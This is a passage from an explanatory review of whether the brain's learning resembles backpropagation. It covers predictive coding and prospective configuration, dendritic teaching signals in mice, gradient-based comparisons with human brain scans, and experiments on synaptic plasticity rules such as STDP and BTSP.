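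Researchers have also adjusted much larger language models without backpropagation, using methods that aren't meant to imitate the cortex. Evolution strategies change all the weights slightly at random, measure the network's performance and then favour the changes that improved it. The two-weight chain from the beginning of the report shows why this works. Raising both weights by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.025. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount lowers it by about 0.015. Since w₁ rose both times, its effect is the average of the two improvements, about 0.02. Since w₂ rose once and fell once, its effect is half the difference between them, about 0.005. Dividing each effect by 0.01, the size of the change in the weight, gives 2 and 0.5, the same changes that backpropagation calculates.

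The only feedback is one number for the whole network. Two runs are enough to separate the effects of two weights, but with billions of weights, the estimate for each one includes noise from the effects of all the others, and averaging out that noise can take an enormous number of runs.

Malladi and colleagues nevertheless used a closely related method in 2023 to fine-tune language models with up to 66 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), with results comparable to backpropagation's on many tasks. But these models had already learned from huge amounts of text through backpropagation. Fine-tuning only adapts what a model has learned, which seems to be much easier for this kind of search than learning a language from nothing. The 66-billion figure is therefore a poor guide to what could be built without backpropagation. In 2025, Sarkar and colleagues did use evolution strategies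 to train a language model from scratch, but it was a recurrent network far smaller than the models in commercial use.

### Prospective configuration

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, claim that ordinary predictive coding, a brain-like rule, can do better than backpropagation. They think its strength comes from the movement of activity during settling, which others had tried to keep small. The settled activity resembles what the network would produce after learning the correct answer, so they call the principle prospective configuration. The weights then change so that the network produces that activity by itself.

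Their main example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The next time it sees a river, it should expect less sound but just as much smell.

The simulated bear has one input neuron for the sight of the river, one hidden neuron, and two output neurons for sound and smell. The input and all three weights are 1, so both predicted outputs are also 1. The correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell, and the learning rate is 0.2.

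Backpropagation computes an error of −1 at the sound output and none at the smell output. It reduces the weight from the hidden neuron to sound and the weight from sight to the hidden neuron, but leaves the weight from the hidden neuron to smell unchanged. Because both expectations depend on the weight from sight, the bear now expects the smell of salmon less strongly, even though that expectation was right.

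Predictive coding holds both outputs at their correct values and lets the hidden activity h settle where the three errors balance:

−(h − 1) + (0 − h) + (1 − h) = 0

This gives h = 0.67. At that level the hidden neuron predicts too little smell, so a positive error of 0.33 appears at the smell output, where there was none before. The weight to smell therefore increases and makes up for most of the loss in the shared weight.

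| After one update | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from sight to hidden neuron | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Weight from hidden neuron to sound | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| Weight from hidden neuron to smell | 1 | 1.04 |
| Expected sound | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Expected smell | 0.8 | 0.97 |

Predictive coding also made less progress on the sound, so it is fairer to measure the side effect relative to that progress. The smell fell by more than half as much as the sound under backpropagation, and by about a sixth as much under predictive coding. With very small steps the fractions are one half and one seventh, so a lower learning rate does not remove the difference.

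A gradient gives the effect of changing each weight alone, but learning changes all the weights together, so the changes can interfere with each other. Song and colleagues measured this interference in random linear networks with up to 25 layers of weights. As depth increased, backpropagation's updates moved the output less and less directly toward the target, while predictive coding's updates kept the output's movement much closer to the target direction.

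Backpropagation repairs the damage on later visits to the river. The delay matters only if the bear has to act before then, as a real animal might. The University of Oxford's *New research shows that the way the brain learns is different from* (2024), the press release for the study, describes the bear concluding that there is no salmon and going hungry. This exaggerates the result, since the simulated expectation only drops to 0.8.

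### The learning tests and their scale

Song and colleagues then compared the two rules in situations an animal might face. Most of these tests used FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories, and a network with just 32 neurons in each hidden layer.

- **Online learning:** The weights changed after every image instead of after a batch. Predictive coding learned faster and reached a lower final error. Backpropagation depended more on averaging over a batch, because its individual updates were more erratic.
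- **Little data:** Predictive coding made fewer errors when the researchers reduced the number of training images per category.
- **Continual learning:** The network alternated between two sets of five categories, with four updates on each set at a time and 84 updates in total. Both sets used the same five output neurons. Predictive coding forgot less of one set while learning the other, and relearned faster.
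- **Changing environments:** The researchers regularly shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs. The advantage of predictive coding was particularly large here, apparently because it could change the affected outputs while disturbing the others less.

Predictive coding also did better than backpropagation on three simple control problems with rewards, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and in training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In a separate test with 60 training images per category, it learned faster than backpropagation, and the difference grew as the networks got deeper, up to 15 layers.

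The researchers searched for the best learning rate separately for each rule, so the comparison was fair in that important respect. But there are several reasons to doubt that the gains would remain against backpropagation as engineers use it.

The most serious limitation is the small size of the network. Song and colleagues explain that they kept it small because the best large networks exceed 95% accuracy on FashionMNIST whatever the learning rule, which leaves no room for a meaningful comparison. Using a small network is a reasonable way to make a difference visible, but it also means that an engineer could remove most of the difference on this task by adding neurons.

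The standard comparison also used plain gradient descent. Engineers have optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight, and some methods account for how changes to different weights interact, which plain gradient descent fails to do in the bear example. The CIFAR-10 test did use Adam, a popular adaptive optimizer, for both rules. But the predictive coding network updated its weights 16 times on each batch, so the researchers made backpropagation do the same. People don't normally train with backpropagation this way, and doing so may have put backpropagation at a disadvantage.

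Each update also took far more computation. The smaller networks could take up to 128 steps to settle and usually stopped after about 60. On a digital computer, backpropagation could make dozens of updates in the same time. Yuhang Song told the University of Oxford that simulating prospective configuration on existing computers is slow and that it needs a new kind of hardware. The extra steps might still be worthwhile for an animal with few experiences and a brain that settles quickly.

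The advantage on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to the stronger network and different training setup in the 2024 benchmark. With the benchmark's larger seven-layer network, ordinary predictive coding was eight points behind backpropagation. Rafal Bogacz, who led the research on prospective configuration, co-wrote the benchmark. It did not test learning from single examples or shifting categories, where the case for prospective configuration is strongest. Less interference is still a plausible advantage in those situations, but the evidence for it comes from very small networks.

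### From simulated learning to the brain

Song and colleagues also fitted both rules to data from human experiments. In one experiment, people moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. Later, the researchers paired the red background with the force that had gone with blue. After that single trial, people moved differently on blue backgrounds, although the trial had shown only red.

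A small network trained with backpropagation could not reproduce this, because its neuron for the blue context was inactive on the red trial and backpropagation does not change the weights from an inactive neuron. In predictive coding, the familiar force activated the blue neuron while the network settled, so the weights from that neuron could change. Prospective configuration also matched brain scans from a gambling task in which people who lost on one option seemed to raise their estimate of the other.

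These results suggest that people use feedback to work out what situation they are in before they learn from it. But other models can do that too, and researchers had already explained the same data with Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs according to the rules of probability. A brain could also infer the situation first and then change its synapses using something close to backpropagation. The networks that fitted the data had at most six neurons, although larger ones gave similar results in the force experiment. Bogacz acknowledged "a big gap" between the abstract models and the brain's known anatomy.

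Performance on hard tasks is still relevant to whether the brain uses a rule. Bartunov and colleagues argue that people learn many complex skills that have little to do with their evolution, so the brain must have a powerful general-purpose learning rule, and a rule that fails on such tasks is a doubtful candidate. They also consider the reply that a rule might fail because the simulated network lacks other things that help a brain, including inborn structure and other forms of plasticity. Success is even less conclusive, because backpropagation succeeds on a wide range of tasks and we still don't know whether the brain uses it.

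Predictive coding and a central controller can settle on nearly the same activity, so Fayyazi and colleagues propose an experiment that uses timing to tell them apart. An experimenter would disturb one area of a sensory pathway and record from the area before it. If errors pass from each area to the one before, as in predictive coding, the earlier area should respond immediately. If a central controller sends the errors, the earlier area should respond only after the disturbance has reached the output.

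## Recordings of teaching signals in the living brain

In a simulation, researchers can calculate how each neuron affects the error and check whether the feedback it receives pushes it the right way, but they usually can't do this in a living animal. Valerio Francioni, who studied the problem at MIT, gave MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences the example of someone learning the piano. Recordings would show brain activity changing as the playing improved, but not which neurons should fire more and which less. Without knowing that, researchers can't recognise a teaching signal, because the same input could be a correction for one neuron and a mistake for another.

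Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by choosing how certain neurons would affect the task. A brain-computer interface converts recorded brain activity directly into an effect outside the body, so whoever programs it knows exactly how each recorded neuron contributes. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the numbers below come from the January 2025 preprint.

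### A task with known effects

Six mice sat with their heads held still under a microscope, facing a screen that showed a striped pattern called a grating. Their neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. In each mouse, the researchers picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons with clear signals in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, where earlier work had found dendrites acting partly on their own. They randomly split these neurons into two equal groups, called P+ and P−. Activity in the P+ neurons rotated the grating toward horizontal, which was the target, and activity in the P− neurons rotated it away.

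The angle depended on the difference d between the average activity of the two groups:

d = mean(P+) − mean(P−)

error = target − d

A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the target so that ordinary activity would reach it on about half of the trials. The mice succeeded on 63% of trials over the first eight days and on 80% over the next six. They improved mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before. The two groups lay side by side and had been equally active at the start, so a general change in alertness could not have caused this difference.

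In the formula, with five neurons in each group, one extra unit of activity in a P+ neuron raises d by 0.2, and one extra unit in a P− neuron lowers d by 0.2. If the error is e, backpropagation would send neuron-specific teaching signals of +0.2e to every P+ neuron and −0.2e to every P− neuron. A scalar teaching signal, such as a burst of dopamine, would be the same for both groups.

### Opposite signals in the two groups

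The cell body and the apical dendrite of a neuron are usually active together, so the researchers compared the size of each event in the dendrite with its size near the cell body. They imaged each cell 15 times a second at each of two depths, one near the base of the apical dendrite, as a stand-in for the cell body, and one just below the point where the dendrite branches. They then fitted a line that predicts the size of the dendritic event from the size of the event near the cell body. The residual is the actual size of the dendritic event minus the predicted size. For example, if an event of size 10 near the cell body usually comes with one of size 6 in the dendrite, a dendritic event of size 8 has a residual of +2. Experiments on brain slices suggest that a positive residual means more of the input arrived at the dendrite.

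The residuals contained some information about how a trial was going. A computer program given only the residuals from the two seconds after the outcome could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time. With residuals from the two seconds before the outcome, it was right 57% of the time, where guessing gets about 50%. These modest accuracies don't show whether different neurons received different signals, because a single signal broadcast to all of them could support the same decoding.

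The more important comparison was between two-second periods of the task in which the error was falling and those in which it was rising. The table gives the average residuals, in standard deviations. The last two columns come from other mice, in which the researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on apical dendrites.

| Error | P+ | P− | P+ with inhibition | P− with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
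| Falling | 0.005 | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rising | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0 |

The dendrites of P+ neurons were more active relative to their cell bodies than those of P− neurons when the error was falling, and less active when it was rising. A single signal broadcast to all the neurons should have shifted both groups in the same direction.

The differences are only about 0.15 standard deviations. The comparison includes 292 P+ neurons, but six mice with at most five each could have no more than 30, so the statistical tests seem to count the same neuron on different days as separate samples. The pattern's appearance in all six mice is therefore stronger evidence than the very small p-values.

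The same pattern could arise even if the dendritic signal has nothing to do with teaching. If strong dendritic input makes a cell fire more, it will make P+ neurons push the grating toward the target and P− neurons push it away. The dendritic signal would then cause the change in error. Francioni and colleagues have a reasonable answer. The residuals are uncorrelated with the size of the event near the cell body, and the pattern remained when they used only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of period. But calcium imaging is too slow to count individual spikes reliably, so they could have missed small differences in firing.

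### The signal tracked the change in the error

Backpropagation's signal depends on how large the error is. The signals in the mice instead depended on whether the error was growing or shrinking.

Suppose the target is 1 and d rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the error falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Then d falls to 0.3 and the error rises to 0.7. The mouse stays short of the target throughout, so backpropagation would keep sending the P+ neurons a positive signal and the P− neurons a negative one. But in the recordings, the relation between the two groups reversed when the grating started to move the wrong way.

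This makes it harder to see how a synapse would use the signal. If stronger dendritic activity always strengthened the active synapses, the P− neurons would gain strength whenever the grating slipped back, which is the opposite of what the mouse needs. A workable rule would need another factor, such as the timing of the input or a separate signal that marks improvement. The dendrites might also receive a steady error signal and cancel its predictable part, as interneurons do in the model by Sacramento and colleagues, leaving mostly the changes. Nobody has tested that explanation on these data.

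In the mice, the dendritic signal followed the change in the error of the whole task. The derivative in O'Reilly's temporal-derivative theory is the change in a neuron's own activity, so the result doesn't directly support his theory.

Francioni and colleagues report that the sign of the signals predicted how the neurons' activity changed over training, as one would expect of a teaching signal. They did not measure any synapses, and they leave open whether the signals change synapses or help control activity from moment to moment.

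### What happens when inhibition silences the dendrites

The MIT group also tested an idea close to Guerguiev and colleagues' suggestion that inhibition of apical dendrites controls learning. They used light to activate a type of interneuron in layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex, throughout the task. The residuals then no longer differed between successful and failed trials, and the opposite signals in the two groups disappeared. The mice succeeded on 51% of trials early in training and 56% later, neither clearly above chance.

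So the mice needed something that this inhibition removed, but it may not have been the teaching signal, because the light also cut the rate of events near the cell bodies by almost 80%. The researchers recalibrated the target for this lower activity, so the task was not impossible from the start. But the mice had far fewer events to explore with, and that alone could have slowed their learning. The light was also on during every trial, so it is hard to tell whether it impaired learning or only performance.

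*Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* describes mice that had to switch from one rule to another. Activating layer 1 interneurons that inhibit dendrites impaired relearning but left previously learned behaviour intact. This makes a general failure of the cortex a less likely explanation, at least in that area and task. The experiment doesn't show what the dendrites were signalling, because learning would also suffer if they only enabled synapses to change without directing how.

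### Dendrites when a movement misses

Researchers can also look for errors during natural movements, although they no longer know what each neuron contributes. In one experiment, mice learned to lick a left or right spout depending on a tone. The researchers then moved both spouts to the right, so a lick along the old path to the right spout hit the left one. After such a miss, some mice immediately tried again further to the right, and at other times gave up or licked the wrong spout again.

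In the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, a small subset of the far branches of apical dendrites became strongly active when a mouse missed and then corrected itself. They were much less active when it missed without correcting itself. The error was the same in both kinds of miss, so the activity in these dendrites was not simply an error signal. The cell bodies, by contrast, responded most strongly on successful trials.

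They don't seem to have caused the correction either, because most of their activity came after the corrective lick had begun. A signal then would be well timed for learning, since it would combine the error with the movement that fixed it, but the experiment did not test whether it changed any synapse. The researchers also imaged dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days, so unlike the MIT group, they could not measure how much a dendrite's activity differed from its own cell body's.

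In both experiments, dendrites carried a signal that the cell body did not, and that signal was more than the plain error. In the MIT task it depended on whether performance was improving, and in the licking task on whether the animal tried again. Both could be the same kind of signal about improvement, but the tasks, brain areas and measurements differ too much to tell.

Both experiments also leave open where the signals come from. Francioni and colleagues suggest they could come from higher cortical areas, neuromodulators or local circuits. In *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026) imaged synapses on the far branches of apical dendrites during a licking task. When one dendrite produced a spike of its own, synaptic input rose for hundreds of milliseconds, and the rise was highly specific to that dendrite.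 The wiring therefore seems precise enough to deliver different feedback to different cells, but this does not show that the feedback carries errors.

### Which learning rules fit neuron-specific feedback

If the signals in the MIT experiment do drive learning, a scalar signal can't be the only feedback these neurons get. A neuromodulator could still contribute, for example by controlling when learning happens, but P+ and P− neurons must also receive different information.

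They also seem to rule out the simplest form of feedback alignment, which relies on the forward weights adapting to the random feedback. In the two-weight chain with a feedback weight of −0.3, w₁ would have kept moving in the wrong direction if w₂ had been fixed at 2. In the MIT task, the computer fixed the weights between the neurons and the grating, so random feedback sent directly to these neurons should have produced no consistent difference between the groups.

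The computer also assigned the neurons at random, so no mouse could have been born with the right feedback. The brain must have learned from experience which neurons had which effect. A mechanism like the weight mirror could do this by comparing random fluctuations in a neuron's activity with the grating movements that follow.

However, neurons that had no direct effect on the grating, but whose activity was correlated with that of the P+ or P− neurons, showed the same pattern in their dendrites. They may have influenced the grating indirectly by driving the P+ or P− neurons, in which case they should have received some credit. Or the feedback may go to groups of neurons that tend to fire together, which would be much cruder than backpropagation.

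The recordings don't rule out backpropagation, target propagation or predictive coding. Each would push P+ neurons up and P− neurons down while the grating is short of its target, and each would need some addition to explain why the recorded signals follow the change in the error. Francioni and colleagues say their data could fit either difference target propagation or something like backpropagation. This is partly because the task has only one output, the angle of the grating. With one output, these methods differ in how large a signal they send but not in how they divide it between the neurons.

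A task with two outputs would distinguish them. For example, a screen could show two dials, A and B. Activity in neuron 1 raises both dials, and activity in neuron 2 raises only B. Dial A is one unit too low, and B is correct.

| Method | Signal to neuron 1 | Signal to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 0 |
| Predictive coding, after settling | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Target propagation with a perfect inverse | 1 | −1 |

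Backpropagation sends no error signal to neuron 2 because dial B has no error yet. Target propagation works out the activity that would set both dials correctly. Neuron 1 has to rise by 1, which would also raise B by 1, so neuron 2 has to fall by 1 to compensate. Predictive coding gives a result between these two. An experimenter could build this task with a brain-computer interface and check whether the dendrite of neuron 2 receives a negative signal. The recordings would have to be much clearer than those made so far, because it is harder to distinguish 0 from −0.2 than a positive signal from a negative one.

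### Gradients and human brain scans

Researchers cannot image single dendrites in healthy people, but they can compare a person's brain activity with the gradients of an artificial network that processes the same pictures. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues at Meta, May 2026) makes this comparison, mainly using DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabelled images. One copy of the network, the student, learns to match the output of another, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The difference between their outputs gives an error for every image.

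The brain data came from two existing collections:

- Functional MRI, which locates activity precisely but slowly through its effects on blood flow, from eight people who each saw 10,000 photographs.
- Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and follows activity much faster, from four people who saw 22,500 images.

For each image, the researchers ran DINOv3 forward, calculated its error and sent the gradients back through its 12 layers. They then tested how well a weighted sum of either the forward activity or the gradients predicted the brain's response to images that weren't used to fit the weights.

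They reasoned that if the cortex does something like backpropagation, the gradients should predict brain activity, and should do so later than the forward activity does, because errors come after the forward pass. The gradients should also move through the visual hierarchy from top to bottom, with those of the deepest layers appearing first in the highest areas.

Gradients from DINOv3 and seven other vision models predicted brain activity, and they improved on predictions from the models' forward activity alone. The improvement was largest in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared.

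However, the gradients did not follow the order that backpropagation predicts, in space or time. Forward activity showed the familiar pattern, in which early layers best match early visual areas and later layers match areas further along (a correlation of 0.35 between an area's distance from the primary visual cortex and its best-matching layer). If gradients travel back through the same hierarchy, their correlation should also be positive, because each layer's gradients should appear in the area that the layer resembles, but it was −0.27. In the MEG data, the gradients of all the layers matched the brain best at the same moment as the last layer's forward activity.

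Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms, even though they represent images in similar ways. The evidence seems too weak for that conclusion. The results do count against the narrower hypothesis that viewing an image sets off a wave of errors that resemble DINOv3's gradients and travel down the visual hierarchy one area at a time.

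Other ways of delivering errors would not produce such a wave. Direct feedback alignment and deep feedback control send the output error to all layers at once, so we would expect roughly simultaneous signals from them, although neither explains the reversed order in space. The MEG analysis kept only 30 measurements per second, so a backward sweep that took less than 33 milliseconds to pass from one area to the next could look almost simultaneous, although the same data did show the forward order.

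### What looking at pictures can reveal about learning

None of the participants in these recordings was learning to recognise the objects in the pictures. The MEG participants kept their eyes still while the images appeared, and the MRI participants did a memory task. This choice is defensible because, if the brain learns by predicting what it sees, it should compute errors all the time, even when there is nothing particular to learn. Raugel and colleagues chose a network that learns without labels partly for that reason.

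A harder problem is that DINOv3's gradients describe how DINOv3 should change. Another learner with the same rule would need different changes if it had already learned different things. In the earlier two-weight chain, with an input of 1 and a target of 2, the gradient for w₁ is −2 when w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2. If w₁ is 1 instead, the output is already right and the gradient is zero, even though both chains use backpropagation on the same example. An adult's visual system has trained for decades on an unknown objective, so there is little reason to expect its errors to resemble those of a network trained on something else.

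The gradients may have predicted brain activity because they resemble real error signals in the cortex. But they also depend on the content of the image in ways that a weighted sum of the forward activity cannot capture, so they could improve the prediction even if the brain computes no gradients.

Untrained networks give another reason for caution. Leutenegger (2026) reports in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* that networks with random weights match the early visual cortex at least as well as trained ones do. Leutenegger is an independent researcher and used brain scans of only three people. If the result holds up, a network can resemble part of the brain because of its architecture and the images it processes, before any learning rule has changed its weights.

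Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that scans of this kind cannot resolve the layers of the cortex or individual synapses, and they suggest recording from inside the brain during controlled learning. The existing data also contain no later change in responses for an error signal to predict. A scanner study could come closer to testing for a teaching signal by training people to tell unfamiliar objects apart and scanning them before, during and after the training. A candidate error signal would then have to predict which responses changed later, and in which direction.

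## Experiments on synaptic change and on fast or reward-driven learning

Francioni and colleagues recorded signals that could guide learning in a neuron, but they did not measure whether any synapse changed. Other researchers have measured synaptic changes, and some of these look unlike gradient descent. A single event can greatly strengthen a synapse that was active seconds earlier, and synapses on different branches of one neuron can follow different rules. The case that biological learning differs in kind from backpropagation relies largely on experiments like these. The strength of that case depends on what triggers the changes, because a sudden change could still reduce an error.

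### Hebbian and spike-timing rules

Researchers study plasticity directly by making two connected neurons fire in a chosen pattern and comparing the synapse's strength before and after. Such experiments led to a more precise version of Hebb's rule, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). A synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and so could have helped cause its spike, but weakens when the sending neuron fires shortly after. The two spikes must occur within tens of milliseconds of each other.

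In *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity* (2025), Madar, Milstein and colleagues review evidence that Hebbian plasticity contributes to learning, but also describe conditions in which the classic timing rule fails. A robust change requires many pairings of spikes in the sending and receiving neurons. Pairing single spikes has little effect if the pairs are repeated slowly. At the calcium levels of a living brain, pairing has no effect unless the receiving neuron fires in bursts.

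In a deep network, even a reliable timing rule would have the same problem as Hebb's original rule, because it uses no information about later connections. O'Reilly calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" for explaining how the cortex trains many layers. That seems right for Hebb's rule alone, but equilibrium propagation lets feedback change the activity and then follows the gradient by subtracting one Hebbian product from another.

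### Rising and falling activity

Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested whether real synapses follow a rule of this kind, which O'Reilly's temporal-derivative theory requires:

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

Here x is the sending neuron's activity and y is the receiving neuron's. The minus sign marks the earlier period, when the network would be predicting, and the plus sign marks the later period, when the outcome would be present.

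The researchers stimulated the incoming fibres in slices of mouse hippocampus at 25 or 50 pulses per second (Hz) for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100. At the same time, they injected a weak or strong current into the receiving neuron to match. They repeated each pattern ten times, with pauses of 400 milliseconds. About half an hour later, they measured the synapse's response to a test pulse.

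The table compares the results with the predictions of two learning rules. For both rules, activity on either side of the synapse has a value of 1 at 25 Hz and 2 at 50 Hz, and the values for the two sides are multiplied in each period. A simple Hebbian rule adds the products from the two periods, while the temporal-derivative rule subtracts the first product from the second.

| Stimulation | Hebbian sum | Temporal difference | Strength afterwards (1 = no change) |
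|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | 5 | 3 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | 5 | −3 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| 25 Hz throughout | 2 | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| 50 Hz throughout | 8 | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

Rising activity strengthened the synapses and falling activity weakened them, even though total activity was the same in both patterns. This is good evidence that the order of activity matters. The constant patterns produced no significant change, even at 50 Hz, where the Hebbian sum is highest.

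Synapses ended up 0.33 stronger after rising activity than after constant 50 Hz activity, but this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Each group had only 11 to 18 cells, and the figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which puts the standard error of the difference at about 0.17. The comparison matters because a simpler rule, in which only the last 100 milliseconds of activity count, would give the same result for both patterns.

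The experiment also changed the activity of both neurons together. In the chain, the input x stays at 1 and only the hidden unit's activity changes when the outcome arrives. The most important test of the theory would therefore keep the sending neuron equally active while the receiving neuron speeds up or slows down. Jang and colleagues did not test this case, and they say that the effects of coordination between the two neurons remain to be explored. The receiving neurons also often fired more slowly than intended, so their activity did not always match the pattern.

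The result is weaker evidence that the neocortex learns by backpropagation than Jang and colleagues suggest when they call it critical support. The slices came from the hippocampus of mice 16 to 18 days old, and the experimenters supplied the activity that a cortex would have to generate from its own predictions and outcomes. O'Reilly is one of the researchers, and his institute helped fund the work, which appeared as a preprint. An independent group could strengthen the case by repeating the experiment in neocortex and changing only the receiving neuron's activity.

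### Plasticity after a single plateau potential

Behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) can change a neuron's response after one event, whereas STDP and the rule that Jang's group tested both need repetition. Jeffrey Magee's group found BTSP while recording from neurons in CA1, the output area of the hippocampus, in mice on a treadmill, as Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) recounts. Some CA1 neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. The group noticed that a silent cell could acquire a place field after a single plateau potential in its dendrites. When the researchers triggered plateaus themselves at one spot on a few laps, the cell usually began to fire near that spot.

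The synapses that strengthened were active up to several seconds before or after the plateau, when the neuron was not firing. Magee's group checked the timescale by comparing laps at different speeds. If the plateau affects inputs from the previous three seconds, a mouse running at 10 centimetres per second covers 30 centimetres in that time, and one running at 30 centimetres per second covers 90. Faster laps should therefore produce wider place fields, and they did. With a window of tens of milliseconds, speed would have hardly changed the width.

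In brain slices, where the group controlled the input, five pairings roughly tripled the strength of synapses that were active during the plateau. Synapses active more than a second earlier also became stronger. Madar and colleagues report that in models fitted to such data, the largest possible change is 8 to 16 times that of STDP.

Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, explain the delay with eligibility traces. A plateau changes the synapses whose traces have not yet faded. If a neighbouring neuron receives the same inputs but has no plateau, its synapses do not change. Nobody is sure what the trace consists of. Calcium signals inside the cell last well under a second, though calcium stores may prolong their effect.

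A plateau can also weaken synapses. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* found that weak inputs tend to strengthen and strong ones to weaken, depending on when they were active. For example, suppose a plateau moves each active synapse halfway toward a strength of 1 if its input coincided with the plateau, and halfway toward 0.2 if the input came three seconds before or after it. A synapse of strength 0.4 would rise to 0.7 in the first case and fall to 0.3 in the second. Another plateau at the same place would then raise the strengthened synapse only to 0.85.

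This resembles error correction because the changes shrink as the synapse approaches a target. But the target is a strength for the synapse itself and does not depend on the network's output. Madar and colleagues also describe a different explanation, in which a plateau strengthens the active synapses and a separate process quickly weakens others to compensate.

Until recently, almost all the evidence came from the hippocampus. Two 2025 preprints extend it to layer 5 of the visual cortex in mice. *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reports that natural and artificial plateaus quickly and persistently changed how neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to images. In slices, pairing an input with a plateau a few times changed specific synapses, even when the two came seconds apart.

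The other, *Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential induced plasticity*, studied a higher visual area while mice learned a task. When the researchers introduced a new rewarded stimulus, some neurons abruptly changed which stimuli they responded to. Plateaus could cause such changes from one trial to the next, whereas rapid trains of ordinary spikes had no effect. The population changed more slowly when the researchers inhibited the far branches where plateaus begin. This is stronger evidence linking the mechanism to learning than a slice experiment can provide, although inhibiting those branches could also have removed other signals.

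It is still uncertain how much of the brain's learning relies on BTSP. Daniel Dombeck, who studies the hippocampus, told Quanta Magazine that his laboratory found BTSP in some hippocampal cells but not in all. From thousands of place fields, Madar and colleagues estimate that neurons produce at most one BTSP-triggering plateau for every 200 spikes in a new environment, and fewer in a familiar one. Experiments on slices of prefrontal cortex found a different relation between timing and synaptic strength. The claim that BTSP isn't Hebbian is also open to dispute. Anant Jain, who studies the chemistry of BTSP, points out that Hebb never required the two neurons to be active within milliseconds of each other.

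### Different rules on one neuron

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses on layer 2 and 3 pyramidal cells in the motor cortex of mice learning a motor task. On the basal dendrites, synapses strengthened if they tended to be active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. On the apical dendrites, synapses were more likely to strengthen if they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses. Blocking the neuron's spikes reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but did not affect plasticity on the apical ones.

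Takaki Komiyama says in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the discovery "fundamentally changes" our understanding of how the brain solves credit assignment. The study is evidence against a single learning rule for every synapse. But a neuron's own spikes and the activity of neighbouring synapses don't carry information about how the neuron affects later parts of the network unless feedback has already shaped that activity. Several rules can also approximate one gradient together, as the three rules in Sacramento and colleagues' circuit do.

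The findings are harder to reconcile with some accounts of how feedback weights are learned. In both the weight mirror and the Kolen-Pollack circuit, a feedback synapse changes according to the forward activity of the neuron whose error it helps to compute. If that synapse is on the neuron's own apical dendrite, blocking the neuron's spikes should interfere with the change, but Wright and colleagues found no such effect. However, they did not show that the synapses they followed carried error feedback, and a circuit with separate error cells might avoid the conflict.

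Other evidence points to separate learning in the apical and basal dendrites. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, trained mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the sound produced larger calcium responses in the far apical branches of auditory cortex neurons, but not in their basal dendrites, and the neurons fired more. Calcium responses depend on inhibition and dendritic excitability as well as synaptic strength, so this is less direct evidence about synapses than Wright's imaging.

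### Learning from a broadcast reward

An animal often learns only whether an action turned out well. Three-factor rules show how a synapse could use that information. They combine the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, stored in an eligibility trace, with a later signal, usually a neuromodulator, as *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* explains. A simple version is:

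Δw ∝ (R − R̄) · E

R is the reward, R̄ is the reward the animal expected and E is the trace. Recently active synapses strengthen when the reward is better than expected and weaken when it is worse. O'Reilly cites evidence that dopamine and other neuromodulators act on eligibility traces in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and more recent evidence that they do so in the neocortex. BTSP has a similar form, but a plateau affects the synapses of one neuron, while a neuromodulator can reach many neurons.

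With a broadcast reward, the brain can find out what each neuron contributed by letting activity vary at random, much as evolution strategies do with weights. Suppose that on every trial each of N neurons is more or less active than usual by a small amount s, with equal probability. Call this variation ξᵢ, so that it equals +s or −s, and let gᵢ be the effect of neuron i's activity on the reward. For small variations the reward changes by the sum of all the effects:

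R − R̄ = Σⱼ gⱼ ξⱼ

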